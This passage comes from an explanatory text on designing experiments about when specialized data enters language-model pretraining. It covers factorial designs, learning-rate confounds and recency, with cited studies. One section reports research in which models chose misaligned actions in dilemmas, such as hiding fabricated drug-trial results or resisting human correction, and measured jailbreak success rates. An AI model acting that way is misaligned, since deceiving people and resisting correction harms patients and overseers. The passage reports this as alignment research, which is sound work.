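Early exposure lowered the final loss by 2.0% for music, 1.5% for proofs and 0.8% for chemistry. With early music data, a model needed only about 114 billion tokens of pretraining to match a late-only model trained on 200 billion. For proofs, a model with early data did better than a late-only model three times its size. Accuracy on a benchmark of competition math problems rose by up to 6 percentage points.

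During fine-tuning, the loss on unseen text began to rise after about five passes, so training the late-only models for longer on the same data couldn't have closed the gap. But the best model with early exposure may have had dozens of passes in all, against about five for the late-only model. The comparison therefore shows that data can usefully be repeated more times in pretraining than in fine-tuning, probably because the ordinary text around it limits overfitting. It doesn't show that the same data works better when it comes early. Timing and amount interact here, since the number of useful passes depends on the stage.

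The late-only models might have absorbed more repetition if the late stage had mixed more ordinary text with the target data. The researchers tried adding 10% or 20% ordinary text to fine-tuning, which slowed the overfitting but didn't close the gap. Pretraining, however, was at least 95% ordinary text. Matching both the 33 passes and the 5% share of target data in a late stage would take another 200 billion tokens, as many as all of pretraining. A late stage with a 50% share would need 20 billion, which is much more feasible and would still match the amount of target data.

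With only 3 or 30 million tokens of music text, the advantage of including it from the start shrank as pretraining got longer, and could turn into a disadvantage. At a 1% share, 200 billion tokens of pretraining repeat a 30-million-token dataset 67 times, and the model overfits. The researchers therefore took a checkpoint from 180 billion tokens and added music text at a 1% share only for the last 20 billion. For the 30-million-token dataset, this worked better than including the music text from the start. With 3 million tokens, even the short late phase repeated the data 67 times, and the model still overfitted.

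Fewer repeats don't seem to explain the success of the late phase, which contained only 200 million music tokens, or about seven passes. Another mixture, with a 0.1% share throughout pretraining, also comes to 200 million tokens, and the late placement seems to have done better, though with ten times the share. This is the closest thing to an equal-amount comparison in the researchers' results, and it goes against their general advice to introduce specialized data as early as possible.

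A weaker form of the design gives the late-only model more data but doesn't test whether even more would help. In *Front-Loading Reasoning* (2025), a model pretrained without reasoning-rich data got twice the usual amount of fine-tuning data. Its average score rose by 7.39%, but the weakest of the models pretrained on reasoning data was still 3.32% ahead. This shows only that doubling the fine-tuning data wasn't enough, though the paper treats it as strong evidence that fine-tuning can't fully replace reasoning data in pretraining. If the score was still rising, three or four times the usual amount might have closed the gap.

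### Choosing a design

The best choice depends partly on how the researcher would use the answer. Moving a block suits a researcher who wants to know whether models go through a sensitive period, because the block can be short and its share stays the same. Splitting a budget suits a developer who controls both pretraining and post-training and intends to use all of a limited supply of target data. Running a late stage until it stops helping suits someone who already has a pretrained model and wants to know whether it would be worth pretraining another with the target data included.

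Cost matters too. If a block moves between five positions, the runs can branch off from checkpoints of one ordinary run. Including the ordinary run itself, the five positions Shinnick and colleagues used would take

1 + 1 + 0.75 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 0 = 3.5

times the cost of ordinary pretraining, plus the blocks, instead of 6. A split budget saves less, because each value of λ changes the data from the start and needs its own pretraining run. Training the late stage until it stops helping takes only two pretraining runs, one with target data and one without.

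It therefore often makes sense for a developer to start with those two runs. If the late-only model matches the early model, and still does so after the kind of fine-tuning that users are likely to do, there is little practical reason to put the target data in pretraining. If it falls short, the next step is an equal-amount comparison, in which the late-only model gets as many target tokens as the early model received in pretraining, mixed with enough ordinary text to prevent overfitting. In either case, it is worth testing the models right after the target data ends, after post-training, and after further fine-tuning, since extra tests take very little compute compared with another pretraining run.

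## Crossing timing with amount in one experiment

An equal-amount comparison measures the effect of timing at one amount of target data, and the effect may differ at another amount. In the invented example with runs A to D, moving the data to the last 40% of training lowered the refusal rate by 4 points with 4 billion target tokens and by 28 points with 1.6 billion. To detect a difference like this, a researcher has to vary timing and amount in the same experiment.

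### How a factorial design works

A *factor* is something the researcher varies, such as the period in which target data appears, and its *levels* are the settings it takes. A *factorial design* includes every combination of the factors' levels. Two periods and two amounts require four runs, and three of each require nine. Runs A to D form the smallest factorial design, with two factors at two levels each.

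The *main effect* of a factor is its effect averaged over the levels of the other factor. In the example, the two effects of amount were 12 and 36 points, so the main effect of amount is 24 points. The main effect of a late start is the average of −4 and −28, or −16 points. No two runs in the example differ by 24 or 16 points. Main effects are a fair summary only when the interaction is small.

A researcher could instead change one thing at a time, with a baseline run, a run with different timing and a run with a different amount. This takes three runs instead of four but gives less precise estimates. If chance shifts each run's result independently, with a standard deviation of σ, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 1.4σ. A main effect compares the average of two runs with the average of two others, which reduces the standard deviation to σ. To match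 that precision by changing one thing at a time, the researcher would need two copies of each run, or six in all, and still couldn't measure the interaction.

The interaction is harder to measure than the main effects. It adds and subtracts four results without averaging any of them, so its standard deviation is 2σ. Measuring it as precisely as a main effect takes four times as many runs. An experiment that reliably detects a 10-point main effect may therefore miss a 10-point interaction.

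### Moral reflections early, late, both or neither

*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* comes close to a factorial design. Its target data are *reflections*, short first-person comments in which a language model evaluates pretraining documents against a *constitution*, a list of 35 principles that the finished assistant should follow. A reflection averages 53 tokens and appears partway through its document, after a special marker. The researchers added reflections to every document that a classifier rated as harmful and to a set of harmless documents with the same number of tokens. Together, these two sets made up about a tenth of all documents.

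The experiment used 3-billion-parameter models trained on 500 billion tokens, with about 2.7 billion tokens of reflections, and 1.7-billion-parameter models trained on 100 billion tokens, with about a fifth as many reflections. At each size, one model got the reflections throughout pretraining, one only in a late stage, one in both periods, and one not at all. A fifth model, which learned nothing from the harmful documents, is not part of this two-by-two design. All the models then received the same post-training on 300,000 conversations whose answers also followed the constitution.

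The main test has 678 questions, each with four possible actions, only one of which follows the constitution. The models didn't see the constitution during the test, and guessing would give 25%. These are the scores of the 1.7-billion-parameter models:

| | No late reflections | Late reflections |
|---|---|---|
| No early reflections | Neither: 26% | Late: 28% |
| Early reflections | Early: 37% | Both: 36% |

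Early reflections added 11 points when there were no late reflections and 8 points when there were, for a main effect of 9.5 points. Late reflections added 2 points when there were no early reflections and subtracted 1 point when there were, for a main effect of 0.5 points.

The two factors here are early and late reflections, not timing and amount. To get at timing and amount, we can count one full set of reflections as one unit, so that the four models got zero, one, one and two units. Three contrasts are then useful:

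Timing: early − late = 37 − 28 = 9

Double against single amount: both − (early + late)/2 = 36 − 32.5 = 3.5

Interaction: both − early − late + neither = 36 − 37 − 28 + 26 = −3

The timing contrast tests whether amount alone can explain the results. If the score were a function h of only the number of units, the early and late models would both score h(1), and the contrast would be zero apart from chance. No choice of h can produce a 9-point gap here, though one could in a start-time experiment.

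The interaction is less informative about timing. If only the amount mattered, it would equal

h(2) − 2h(1) + h(0)

which is negative whenever the second unit adds less than the first. Diminishing returns could therefore produce the −3 without any effect of timing. On average, the first unit added 6.5 points and the second added 3.5. But this average combines two very different results, because adding early reflections to the late model raised its score by 8 points, while adding late reflections to the early model lowered it by 1.

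With 678 questions, each score has a standard error of about 1.8 points. If we treat the models' errors as independent, the standard error is about 2.5 points for the timing contrast and 3.6 for the interaction. Of the two, only the timing contrast is clearly different from zero. Rounding the four scores to whole numbers could also shift the interaction by up to 2 points. The standard errors don't include variation between training runs, because each cell has only one run.

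On the 217 hardest questions, the early model scored 35% and the other models scored between 27% and 29%. The model with twice the reflections therefore did worse than the early model, though with so few questions the difference could easily be due to chance.

### Values and jailbreaks give different answers

Among the 3-billion-parameter models, the early model scored 66.7% on the constitution test, against 55.2% for the model without reflections. On the hardest questions, the early model beat the late model by 14 points and the model without reflections by 18, so late reflections alone added about 4 points.

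The researchers also used moral dilemmas that the training data did not target. In each one, an AI system chooses between two actions, such as reporting fabricated results in a trial of a life-saving drug or hiding them so that patients can still get it. The early model chose a misaligned action 18 points less often than the model without reflections and about 19 points less often than the late model. The model with reflections in both periods did about as well as the early one. Late reflections made almost no difference whether or not the model had early ones, so the interaction was close to zero. (The smaller models hardly differed on these dilemmas.) But in dilemmas about resisting human correction, the model without reflections did best.

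The choices in these dilemmas also indicate how a model ranks its values. The researchers asked another AI model which of 16 values the constitution favors and compared its answer with each model's ranking. The two models with early reflections matched that answer on 75% and 65% of the pairs of values it ordered, compared with 28% to 32% for the others, including the late model. With only 16 values to rank, none of these figures differs significantly from the 50% expected by chance, but the pattern fits the other results.

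A *jailbreak* is a prompt designed to get a model to comply with a harmful request it would normally refuse. The researchers used eight sets of harmful requests, most of which included jailbreaks. For most sets, they counted an attack as successful if any of five sampled answers was harmful. All three 3-billion-parameter models with reflections resisted better than the one without, but on these requests the late model and the model with both did better than the early one. Among the smaller models, average attack success rates ranged only from 13.9% to 19.4%, so timing can't have changed the rate by more than 5.5 percentage points.

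An earlier blog post, also called *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, favored early reflections for resisting jailbreaks. Across five sets of attacks, it reported that attacks succeeded an average of 1.7% of the time against the early 1.7-billion-parameter model, a rate 63% lower than for the model without reflections. A reader pointed out that the gap between the early and late models came mostly from one set, on which attacks succeeded 6% of the time against the late model and never against the other two models. The researchers largely agreed and said that the tests were close to saturated, meaning that nearly all attacks failed against every model. The early model no longer had an advantage on the harder tests in the later paper.

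Timing therefore mattered a good deal for values and little for jailbreak resistance, in the same models with the same target data. The contrast grew after the researchers fine-tuned the 3-billion-parameter models on chemistry text. The two models with early reflections still had the best scores on values, but direct harmful requests now worked 20% to 60% of the time, up from about 2%, and early reflections gave no clear protection. Whether safety data should come early therefore depends on which behavior a developer wants it to change.

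### Post-training as a third factor

The researchers also varied the post-training, pairing the same prompts with either answers written to follow the constitution or the original answers from public datasets. They crossed this third factor with the schedule of reflections, and it changed some results more than timing did. For the 3-billion-parameter model with reflections in both periods, the average attack success rate was 12% with the constitution-based answers and 39% with the original ones.

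On the moral dilemmas, early reflections helped only with the constitution-based answers. An experiment with ordinary post-training would probably have found no effect of timing on the dilemmas. The researchers explain this by proposing that early reflections teach the model a character with certain values, and that post-training has to connect the assistant to this character before those values show up in its answers.

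Results from before post-training support the idea that the two stages work together. At that point, the early 3-billion-parameter model scored 52.1% on the constitution test and the model without reflections scored 49.3%, a gap that could be due to chance. The moral dilemmas did show an interaction. The late stage reduced misaligned choices from 67.1% to 56.9% in the model with early reflections but had little effect in the model without them. After post-training, the early model did just as well without the late stage, so whether an interaction appears can depend on when the researcher measures.

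### What else differs between the early and late models

Matching the reflections across the early and late models is a valuable control, but the models did not train on all the same ordinary text. The paper states that they trained on exactly the same tokens that counted toward the loss, but according to its appendix, the late stage replaced the end of ordinary pretraining, and the model learned only from the reflections during that stage. The download page for the larger model with reflections in both periods, dlab-spp's *t0-mt-3b-base*, lists the late stage as starting from step 225,000 of the early run. The early run continued to step 254,313, so the late stage replaced about 58 billion tokens of ordinary training.

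The two larger models with a late stage did slightly worse on tests of general ability. The researchers suggest this was due to chance or competition for the model's capacity. It might also be because both models missed the last part of ordinary pretraining, when the learning rate falls and loss usually drops quickly.

The model with both sets got a little less than twice the reflections, because its first pass stopped 88% of the way through. The second pass also repeated the same reflections. Repetition probably isn't the main reason doubling the amount added so little, since Chai and Xiong found that a second pass is worth nearly as much as fresh text, at least for loss. New reflections on other documents might still have taught the model more.

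The annotated documents also appeared twice in the late model's training, first as ordinary text without comment and later as context for the reflections. In the early model's training, each document appeared once, together with its reflection. The late model had more exposure to harmful text, and its first exposure came without any judgment attached. Either difference could have weakened the reflections' effect.

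The early and late models also differed in reflection density and learning rate. Reflections made up about 0.55% of the early model's training tokens but all the tokens that the late model learned from in its final stage. The learning rate averaged about 94% of its peak over the early run and 50% over the late stage, where it fell steadily to zero.

It is hard to confirm even that the early and late models saw the same volume of reflections. The late stage of the larger models lasted 72,895 steps, a length the researchers say they chose to match the early model's volume. If each step contained 960 sequences, as in pretraining, the stage had room for 70 million documents, but only 51.4 million had reflections. The late stage may have used smaller batches, or the late model may have seen some reflections more than once. Reporting the number of passes would settle this.

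Another control, a late stage with short summaries instead of reflections, would show whether the stage itself changes the model's behavior. For the early schedule, the researchers trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model with such summaries. On the constitution test, it scored close to the model trained with neither summaries nor reflections, which suggests that the content of the reflections mattered, not just the extra text.

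### Crossing start time with share

Liu and colleagues also varied two factors together, the start time and the share of code. They trained models with 70 and 160 million parameters, introducing code after 12 to 105 billion tokens at shares from 10% to 80%. Every run ended at 128 billion tokens.

The table adds the average learning rate for the three combinations discussed earlier, in which the loss on code got worse with each later start even though the share was higher. The learning rates come from the cosine schedule, which warms up over the first 10% of training.

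| Start (billion tokens) | Share of code | Amount of code (billion tokens) | Average learning rate on code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 10% | 8.6 | 35% of peak |
| 63 | 20% | 13.0 | 22% of peak |
| 84 | 30% | 13.2 | 11% of peak |

The amounts in the second and third rows are nearly equal. Liu and colleagues suggest that the third model did worse because it had lost *plasticity*, the ability to adapt to new kinds of data.

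The learning rate is another possible cause. As a rough guide, we can multiply each amount by its average learning rate, which gives 3.0, 2.9 and 1.5. The third model's value is only about half the second's, so the lower learning rate could account for its worse result without any loss of plasticity. The learning rate explains the difference between the first two models less well, since their values are almost the same, and the higher share may have contributed there. The mathematical model in the paper doesn't help decide between these explanations, because it only assumes that later updates have less influence, and a falling learning rate would have that effect too.

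Another comparison in the paper has a larger difference in the amount of code. One model trained on 20% code from 12.6 billion tokens onward, and another switched to pure code at 83 billion. The first saw about 23 billion tokens of code and the second about 45 billion. Liu and colleagues then fine-tuned both on Python programs. At 160 million parameters, the final loss was 2.134 with early code and 2.219 with late code, compared with 2.314 for a model that had only web text before fine-tuning. Late code reduced the loss about half as much as early code, with nearly twice the tokens. At 70 million parameters, it reduced the loss about five-sixths as much.

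A similar comparison with math also favored the earlier mixture, but it is harder to interpret. Training on pure math from the 105-billion-token mark to the end would take 23 billion tokens, but the paper lists only 12 billion tokens of math data. The late model therefore probably trained on much of its math twice, even though Liu and colleagues chose the start times to avoid repetition.

In the study's clearest interaction, an 80% share of code did best when code started early but did much worse than a 10% share when code started at 105 billion tokens, even though the 80% run had 18.4 billion tokens of code and the 10% run had 2.3 billion. Both late runs had the same learning rate, so a low learning rate alone can't explain why more code was worse. But the run with more code also had a higher share of code and 16 billion fewer tokens of web text, and the experiment can't show which of these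 made the results worse.

To cross start time with amount, a researcher would set the share from the desired amount:

share = amount / (128 − start)

To include 13 billion tokens of code, the code share must be about 11%, 20% or 57% for runs that start adding code at 12, 63 or 105 billion tokens, respectively. Halving those shares gives three more runs with 6.5 billion tokens of code each. Together, the six runs measure the effect of start time at two fixed amounts, although the share still rises with a later start.

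### Percentage points or log-odds

A rate can't go below 0% or above 100%, so a factor that has a large effect on a rate near 50% often has a small one near the limits. This can create an interaction in percentage points even if the two factors work independently. The *log-odds* scale stretches out the ends. For a rate p, the odds are p/(1 − p), and the log-odds are

ln(p / (1 − p))

A rate of 50% has log-odds of 0, 80% has 1.39 and 94% has about 2.77. The refusal rates below are invented.

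| | 1 billion target tokens | 4 billion target tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Late | 50% | 80% |
| Early | 80% | 94% |

More data adds 30 percentage points when it comes late and 14 when it comes early. The main effects of amount and of an early start are both 22 points, and the interaction is 14 − 30 = −16 points. The amount of data seems to matter much less when the data comes early.

The interaction disappears in log-odds. The odds of refusal are 1 and 4 in the late row, and 4 and about 16 in the early row. More data multiplies the odds by 4 in both rows, which adds 1.39 to the log-odds, and an earlier start does the same in both columns. The gain in percentage points is smaller in the early row only because the rate is already close to 100%. An equal gain in both rows would put the last cell at 110%.

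The scale can also have the opposite effect. Suppose more data raises the refusal rate from 50% to 65% when it comes late and from 80% to 95% when it comes early. Both gains are 15 points, so there is no interaction in percentage points. In log-odds, the gains are 0.62 and 1.56, an interaction of 0.94. The added early data removes three-quarters of the remaining failures to refuse, while the added late data removes 30%.

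Percentage points suit most questions about safety, but log-odds are usually better for testing whether timing changes how the model responds to more data, especially when some rates are close to 0% or 100%.

For the 1.7-billion-parameter models in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, the choice of scale makes little difference. The interaction on the constitution test is −3 points, or about −0.15 in log-odds. All four scores lie between 26% and 37%, a range where log-odds rise almost linearly with the score. However, guessing would score 25% on this test, and ordinary log-odds do not account for this effective lower limit. The model without reflections scored only one point above it, so it may have had less room to show a difference than its score suggests.

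Log-odds are infinite at 0% and 100%. The set of attacks from the blog post had success rates of 0% and 6%, a difference of 6 points that has no finite value in log-odds. That set contains 50 prompts in the later paper, so 6% would be three of them. Using a harder test is usually better than adding a small number to each count, which avoids infinite values but makes the result depend heavily on the number added.

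Averaging several tests can hide the same problem. Across the five larger models in the later paper, two of the eight sets of attacks succeeded less than 1% of the time, while the strongest succeeded 45% of the time. Those two sets can hardly show any improvement but still count for a quarter of the average. An effect of timing that appears only on the strongest attacks will look much smaller in the average, so researchers should also report the interaction between timing and amount for each set.

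### Which runs to leave out

A full grid is often too expensive, but its runs differ in usefulness and cost. Timing makes no difference when the amount of target data is zero, so one control run serves every period. A grid with three periods and four amounts, one of them zero, therefore needs 10 runs instead of 12.

Suppose each run lasts 100 billion tokens. The target data appears in a 20-billion-token stretch that starts at 0, 40 or 80 billion tokens and contains 1, 2 or 4 billion target tokens. Runs with later target data can branch from checkpoints of the control run, so they need less compute. The table shows one reasonable choice of runs to keep.

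| Stretch starts at | 1 billion | 2 billion | 4 billion | Cost of each run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | keep | drop | keep | 100 billion tokens |
| 40 billion | drop | keep | drop | 60 billion tokens |
| 80 billion | keep | keep | keep | 20 billion tokens |

With the control run, the full grid takes 640 billion tokens of training and the reduced grid takes 420 billion, about a third less. The four corner runs give the main effects and the interaction between the extremes. The three late runs take little training and show whether the response to amount levels off or peaks at an intermediate amount. The middle run is a check on the others. If its result lies well outside the range of the corner results, the most useful run to add is the early one with the same amount, since the reduced grid already includes the late one.

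The reduced grid could still miss an effect that occurs only in the dropped cells, such as a sensitive period in the middle of training that matters only when there is little target data. A researcher who suspects such a period should keep the middle row and drop the runs with 2 billion tokens instead.

The worst runs to keep are those along a diagonal. With 4 billion tokens early, 2 billion in the middle and 1 billion late, timing and amount change together, as they do in a start-time experiment. The other diagonal gives more data to the runs that start later, much as the three combinations of Liu and colleagues did. It can show that more data doesn't make up for a late start, but if the runs that start later do better, the researcher can't tell whether timing or amount is responsible.

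If the budget allows only three runs with target data, two should use the same amount at different times, preferably the amount the developer expects to use. The third should use a different amount in one of those two periods. These runs give one estimate of the effect of timing and one of the effect of amount, but the researcher has to assume that timing and amount don't interact. It also helps to avoid combinations likely to score near 0% or 100%, where differences are hard to see.

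Researchers can use the same reasoning to choose the best run to add to an existing experiment. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, no two of the four models differ in the number of reflections but spread them over training in the same way. A fifth model with half the reflections early and half late would fill this gap. It would have about half as many reflections as the model with both, in nearly the same pattern, and the same number as the early and late models. At 1.7 billion parameters, it would take about 800 GPU-hours, roughly as much as one ordinary pretraining run at that size.

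## Telling a sensitive period from recency and learning rate

A difference in an equal-amount comparison can have causes other than a sensitive period. Later data has the advantage of *recency*, because little training follows that could overwrite it. The learning rate may also have been higher when one of the models reached the target data. Either factor can produce a large difference even if the models' sensitivity never changes.

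### A model with one parameter

Take a model with a single parameter θ. Each training example pulls θ towards some value x, and the loss is ½h(θ − x)², where h is a constant that controls how steeply the loss rises. The gradient is h(θ − x), so one gradient step gives

θₖ = (1 − ηh) θₖ₋₁ + ηh xₖ

Let ordinary examples pull θ towards 0 and target examples pull it towards 1. A target example at step k then adds ηh to θ, and every later step multiplies what remains of that addition by 1 − ηh. After T steps, the example's weight in the finished model is

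wₖ = ηh (1 − ηh)^(T − k)

Suppose ηh is 0.01 and training lasts 1,000 steps. An example at step 900 has 100 steps after it and an example at step 100 has 900, so the later example counts 0.99^100 / 0.99^900 ≈ 3,100 times as much. This difference is entirely due to recency, because the model responds to an example in the same way at every step and so has no sensitive period.

If the learning rate changes during training, the weight becomes

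wₖ = ηₖh × (1 − ηₖ₊₁h) × … × (1 − η_T h)

A low rate at step k weakens the example, while low rates afterwards protect it. The balance between the two depends on the schedule:

| ηh at step k | Where an example counts most | Weight at step 900 ÷ weight at step 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 throughout | last step | 3,100 |
| falls in a straight line from 0.01 to 0 | around step 684 | 6.1 |
| 1/k | equal everywhere | 1 |
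| 1/(2k) | first step | 0.33 |

With the straight-line fall, an example near step 684 counts twice as much as one at step 900 and 12 times as much as one at step 100. A researcher who moved a block of target data through such a run would find that its effect peaked two-thirds of the way through, and could easily mistake this for a sensitive period. With a rate of 1/k, θ is the average of all the values so far, so timing makes no difference. Halving that rate gives early data more weight than later data.

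A real network has many parameters, and it can forget some things within a few hundred steps and keep others to the end of training. But the example still gives a useful test for a sensitive period. To show one, a researcher has to find a stage when the same data changes the model more *at the same learning rate*, or when the change lasts longer *under the same later training*.

### Where trained models retain their data best

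In *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs* (2025), Bergsma, Dey and Hestness measure this weighting in real language models. They train a model on well-mixed data, then compute the finished model's loss on each training batch, in the original order. The resulting *training re-evaluation curve* would be flat if the model retained every batch equally well, and it dips where the model retained its data best.

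The curve's shape depends mainly on the optimizer. AdamW, the usual choice for language models, shrinks every parameter slightly at each step, by a fraction ηλ, where λ is a setting called *weight decay*. The finished parameters are therefore a weighted sum of all the updates, and the weight of update i is

cᵢ = ηᵢλ × (1 − ηᵢ₊₁λ) × … × (1 − η_T λ)

This is the one-parameter formula with λ in place of h. At a constant learning rate, an update lasts for roughly 1/(ηλ) steps. Dividing by the length of the run gives the optimizer's *timescale* as a fraction of training:

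τ = 1/(ηλT)

Bergsma and colleagues measured 600 curves in models with 111 million to 3.9 billion parameters. For a given schedule, runs with the same τ had curves of nearly the same shape, whether they reached that τ by changing the learning rate, the weight decay or the batch size. A larger τ moved the lowest point earlier. To predict a curve in advance, they used

predicted loss = 1 − c^0.5 × t^m

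where t is the fraction of training completed, c is the update weight at that point, and the loss is on a relative scale. They fitted a rule for the exponent m on their smallest models. The predicted shapes had a correlation of about 98% with the measured ones, even for models with 3.3 billion parameters.

The factor t^m is close to zero early in training, so models retain early batches even less well than you would predict from the update weights alone. Bergsma and colleagues think this happens because the best direction for a batch shifts as the rest of the model changes, so early updates stop being useful. The stage of training does matter in this respect, but the early stage has the weakest lasting effect.

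They then tested whether the curve shows where to put valuable data. Their 610-million-parameter models trained on 50 billion tokens, including a 5-billion-token block rich in code. For each of three learning-rate schedules, they trained ten models, each with the block in a different tenth of the run. The amount, share and duration were the same every time. Under all three schedules, the model whose block sat at the lowest point of the curve had the lowest loss on new code-rich text. One schedule cut the learning rate to 1% of its peak after 70% of training, and the best position under that schedule came before the cut.

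The table for the one-parameter model predicts something similar for the end of training. *Straight to Zero* (2025) reports that models with a constant learning rate, or one that falls only to a tenth of its peak, strongly overfit to the last data they see. Models whose rate falls linearly to zero do best on batches from slightly before the end.

The learning rate can also hide an effect. Meta found that a final stretch of training on math problems greatly improved its Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters but did not improve the one with 405 billion. Bergsma and colleagues point out that the larger model's final stretch was only 40 million tokens, or about three gradient steps, during which an already tiny learning rate fell to zero. The result therefore doesn't show that the larger model had nothing left to learn from such data.

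### When the learning rate reverses the result

A stronger test is to keep the data schedules the same and change only the learning rate. *Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* does this in more than 250 runs. One set of runs took a 630-million-parameter model already trained on 200 billion tokens of web text and trained it on another 21 billion tokens, 2.1 billion of them math. Some runs saved all the math for the end and trained on it alone, while others started it earlier and mixed it with web text.

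Math mixed in earlier gave the lower final loss on math when the learning rate fell throughout the 21 billion tokens, but the pure block of math at the end did best when the rate was constant. The same reversal occurred with larger amounts of math and in a 3-billion-parameter model of a different design. Starting the math earlier also meant that it made up a lower share of the mix, so neither result isolates timing. But the data was the same under both learning-rate schedules, so it can't explain the reversal.

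Luo, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *How Learning Rate Decay Wastes Your Best Data in Curriculum-Based LLM Pretraining*, found a related effect when they sorted 30 billion tokens by quality. At a constant learning rate, 1.5-billion-parameter models that got the best text last had a clearly lower loss on held-out high-quality text than models that got all the text in random order. The advantage shrank when the learning rate decayed for longer or to a lower value at the end of training, and under cosine decay random order did better.

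Their benchmark scores fit this less well, though the differences are small enough that they could be due to chance. Saving the best text for last lowered the average score by 0.2 points under a stable-then-decay schedule, but raised it by 0.6 under cosine decay and by 1.0 when they kept the learning rate constant and averaged the last six checkpoints.

The constant-rate result is also not evidence that models are more sensitive late in training. When Luo and colleagues reversed the order, loss on high-quality text rose as the model moved on to poorer text, as expected from recency.

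A smaller experiment in the *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) shows that the choice of learning-rate schedule could decide a study's conclusion. The developers raised the share of curated data in the last 10% of training. This gave the best score of their four runs with a stable-then-decay schedule, but slightly lowered the score with cosine decay. They suspect that the learning rate at the end of cosine decay was too low for the model to adapt. In their setup, the rate over the last 10% of training averages about 11% of its peak with cosine decay and about 55% with the stable-then-decay schedule, assuming the latter's decay is linear.

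### Recency in a large model

Web pages are dated, which makes recency easy to see. *Understanding Data Temporality Impact on Large Language Models Pre-training* (Fabre, Pilchen and colleagues, 2026) compares two 6-billion-parameter models, each trained on 2.5 trillion tokens. One trained on web crawls from 2018 to 2025 in chronological order, and the other on shuffled crawls from 2020 to 2024. The paper tests both on more than 7,000 questions whose answers change over time, such as who coached a certain basketball team in a given year.

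After each year's crawls, the chronological model was most accurate on the year just before its cutoff, and its accuracy on older years gradually fell. The shuffled model did best on 2015 and 2020 and was close to chance on 2024. Fabre and colleagues suggest that it did better on older facts because they recur in successive crawls, which is an effect of quantity.

The amount of data is a less likely reason for the chronological model's lead on recent facts, because that model got about 315 billion tokens from each year, while the shuffled model got about 500 billion if it drew evenly on its five years. This comparison isn't exact, since pages from 2025 also mention events of 2024. The experiment can't show whether the model was more receptive at any particular stage, because later stages always had more recent data.

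How quickly an effect fades also depends on what the model trains on next. In an experiment from *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026), researchers taught a model one fact and then ten others, presenting each fact either as a single repeated statement or through varied examples. The model retained the original fact 44% to 48% of the time when the ten later facts came as varied examples, which was 37.6 percentage points more, on average, than when they came as repeated statements. Two models can therefore train for equally long after the target data and still forget it at very different rates.

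Even identical later training may not remove every trace of training order. Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025), in *Fresh in Memory*, fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter model on six sets of facts about people with made-up names, one set after another. A simple classifier using only the model's activations could then tell names in the first set from names in the last with more than 90% accuracy. After 30 more passes through all six sets mixed together, accuracy was still about 63%, compared with 50% for guessing.

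The activations reflect the amount of training as well as recency, however. When Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained the model on one set for 15 passes instead of 5, that set's activations shifted in the same direction as if the model had seen the set more recently.

### Evidence for early effects

The best-known evidence for sensitive periods in neural networks comes from image recognition. In *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017) imitated a childhood cataract by blurring the training images, then switching to clear ones. Every network got 160 passes through the clear images after the blur ended. If the blur lasted longer than the first 40 to 60 passes, the network did not recover, and its final error was up to three times as high as normal.

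That experiment changed both the amount of blur and its timing. In a second version, the blur always lasted 40 passes but began at different points. It did the most harm when it began around pass 30 and little or none when it began late. Recency can't explain this, because late blur would then have done the most harm. A falling learning rate could explain it, since early data would change the network more, but Achille and colleagues also found a critical period with a fixed learning rate.

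The effect depended on the kind of data. Upside-down images and scrambled labels did no lasting harm, and pure noise did less harm than blur. The suggested explanation is that the network wrongly learns from blurred images that fine detail doesn't exist. It isn't clear what the equivalent of blur would be in text.

Language models don't seem to have a critical period for learning a second language. In *Investigating Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition through Neural Language Models*, Constantinescu, Pimentel and colleagues (2024) trained small models on English and either German or Finnish, making six passes through 600 million tokens of each language. Some models got both languages from the start, and others got English only after finishing the first language. If there were a critical period, the models that started English later would have been worse at it. They were as good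 or slightly better, even when training on the first language lasted 48 passes.

Recency may have helped the late starters. Their average English token came three-quarters of the way through training, compared with halfway for the other models, and they also started English with a fresh optimizer. The experiment therefore rules out a large loss of the ability to learn, but it could have missed a small one.

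The same models forgot nearly all of their first language once training on it stopped, unless it continued alongside training on the second. Constantinescu and colleagues produced something like a human critical period only by adding a penalty for changing the parameters that mattered most for the first language. The models then kept more of that language but learned English, their second, much less well.

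*Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models* argues the opposite, that early data can limit what a model learns later, an effect it calls *primacy bias*. Models with 100 million to 1 billion parameters spent the first half of training on either English or other data (code, math, German or Finnish). All then trained on the same mixture, with English in three of every four steps, at a constant learning rate. The models that began with other data ended with a higher loss on English.

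The English-first models trained on English in 87.5% of all steps and the others in only 37.5%, so the English-first models had 2.3 times as much English. The amount probably mattered a good deal, because even the billion-parameter models trained on only about 1.4 billion bytes of text. A useful control would be a new model trained only on the second half of the training data, which would get the same English as the models that began with something else, but nothing before it. If it reached a lower English loss than they did, their early data must have done harm.

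The paper's experiments with small image classifiers are more convincing. Networks that spent 30,000 steps on images with random labels did worse at the real task than the other networks, even after 120,000 more steps, mostly on correct labels. The other networks had only a third more training on the real task, and all the networks trained until their accuracy leveled off. The gap nearly disappeared in wide networks.

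Other work also suggests that early effects are weaker in larger models. In *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining*, Elgaar and Amiri (2026) sorted the same text samples by measures such as the variety of verbs. Sorted data made training more stable in small models, but the differences had narrowed in models with 410 million parameters. Reversing the order lost much of the gain in accuracy. Judging by statistics of their parameters, models went through the same sequence of phases whatever the order of the data. If that holds more generally, researchers could look for sensitive periods by phase instead of by token count. But sorting by verbs also changed when the model saw code, web pages and scientific abstracts, so the gain may have little to do with verbs.

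### Controls and what they cost

The most useful control is to introduce the target data while the learning rate is constant. The researcher trains one model on ordinary text at a constant learning rate and saves checkpoints, for example after 20, 50 and 80 billion tokens. The researcher then continues training separately from each checkpoint, with a 2-billion-token block of target data in place of ordinary text.

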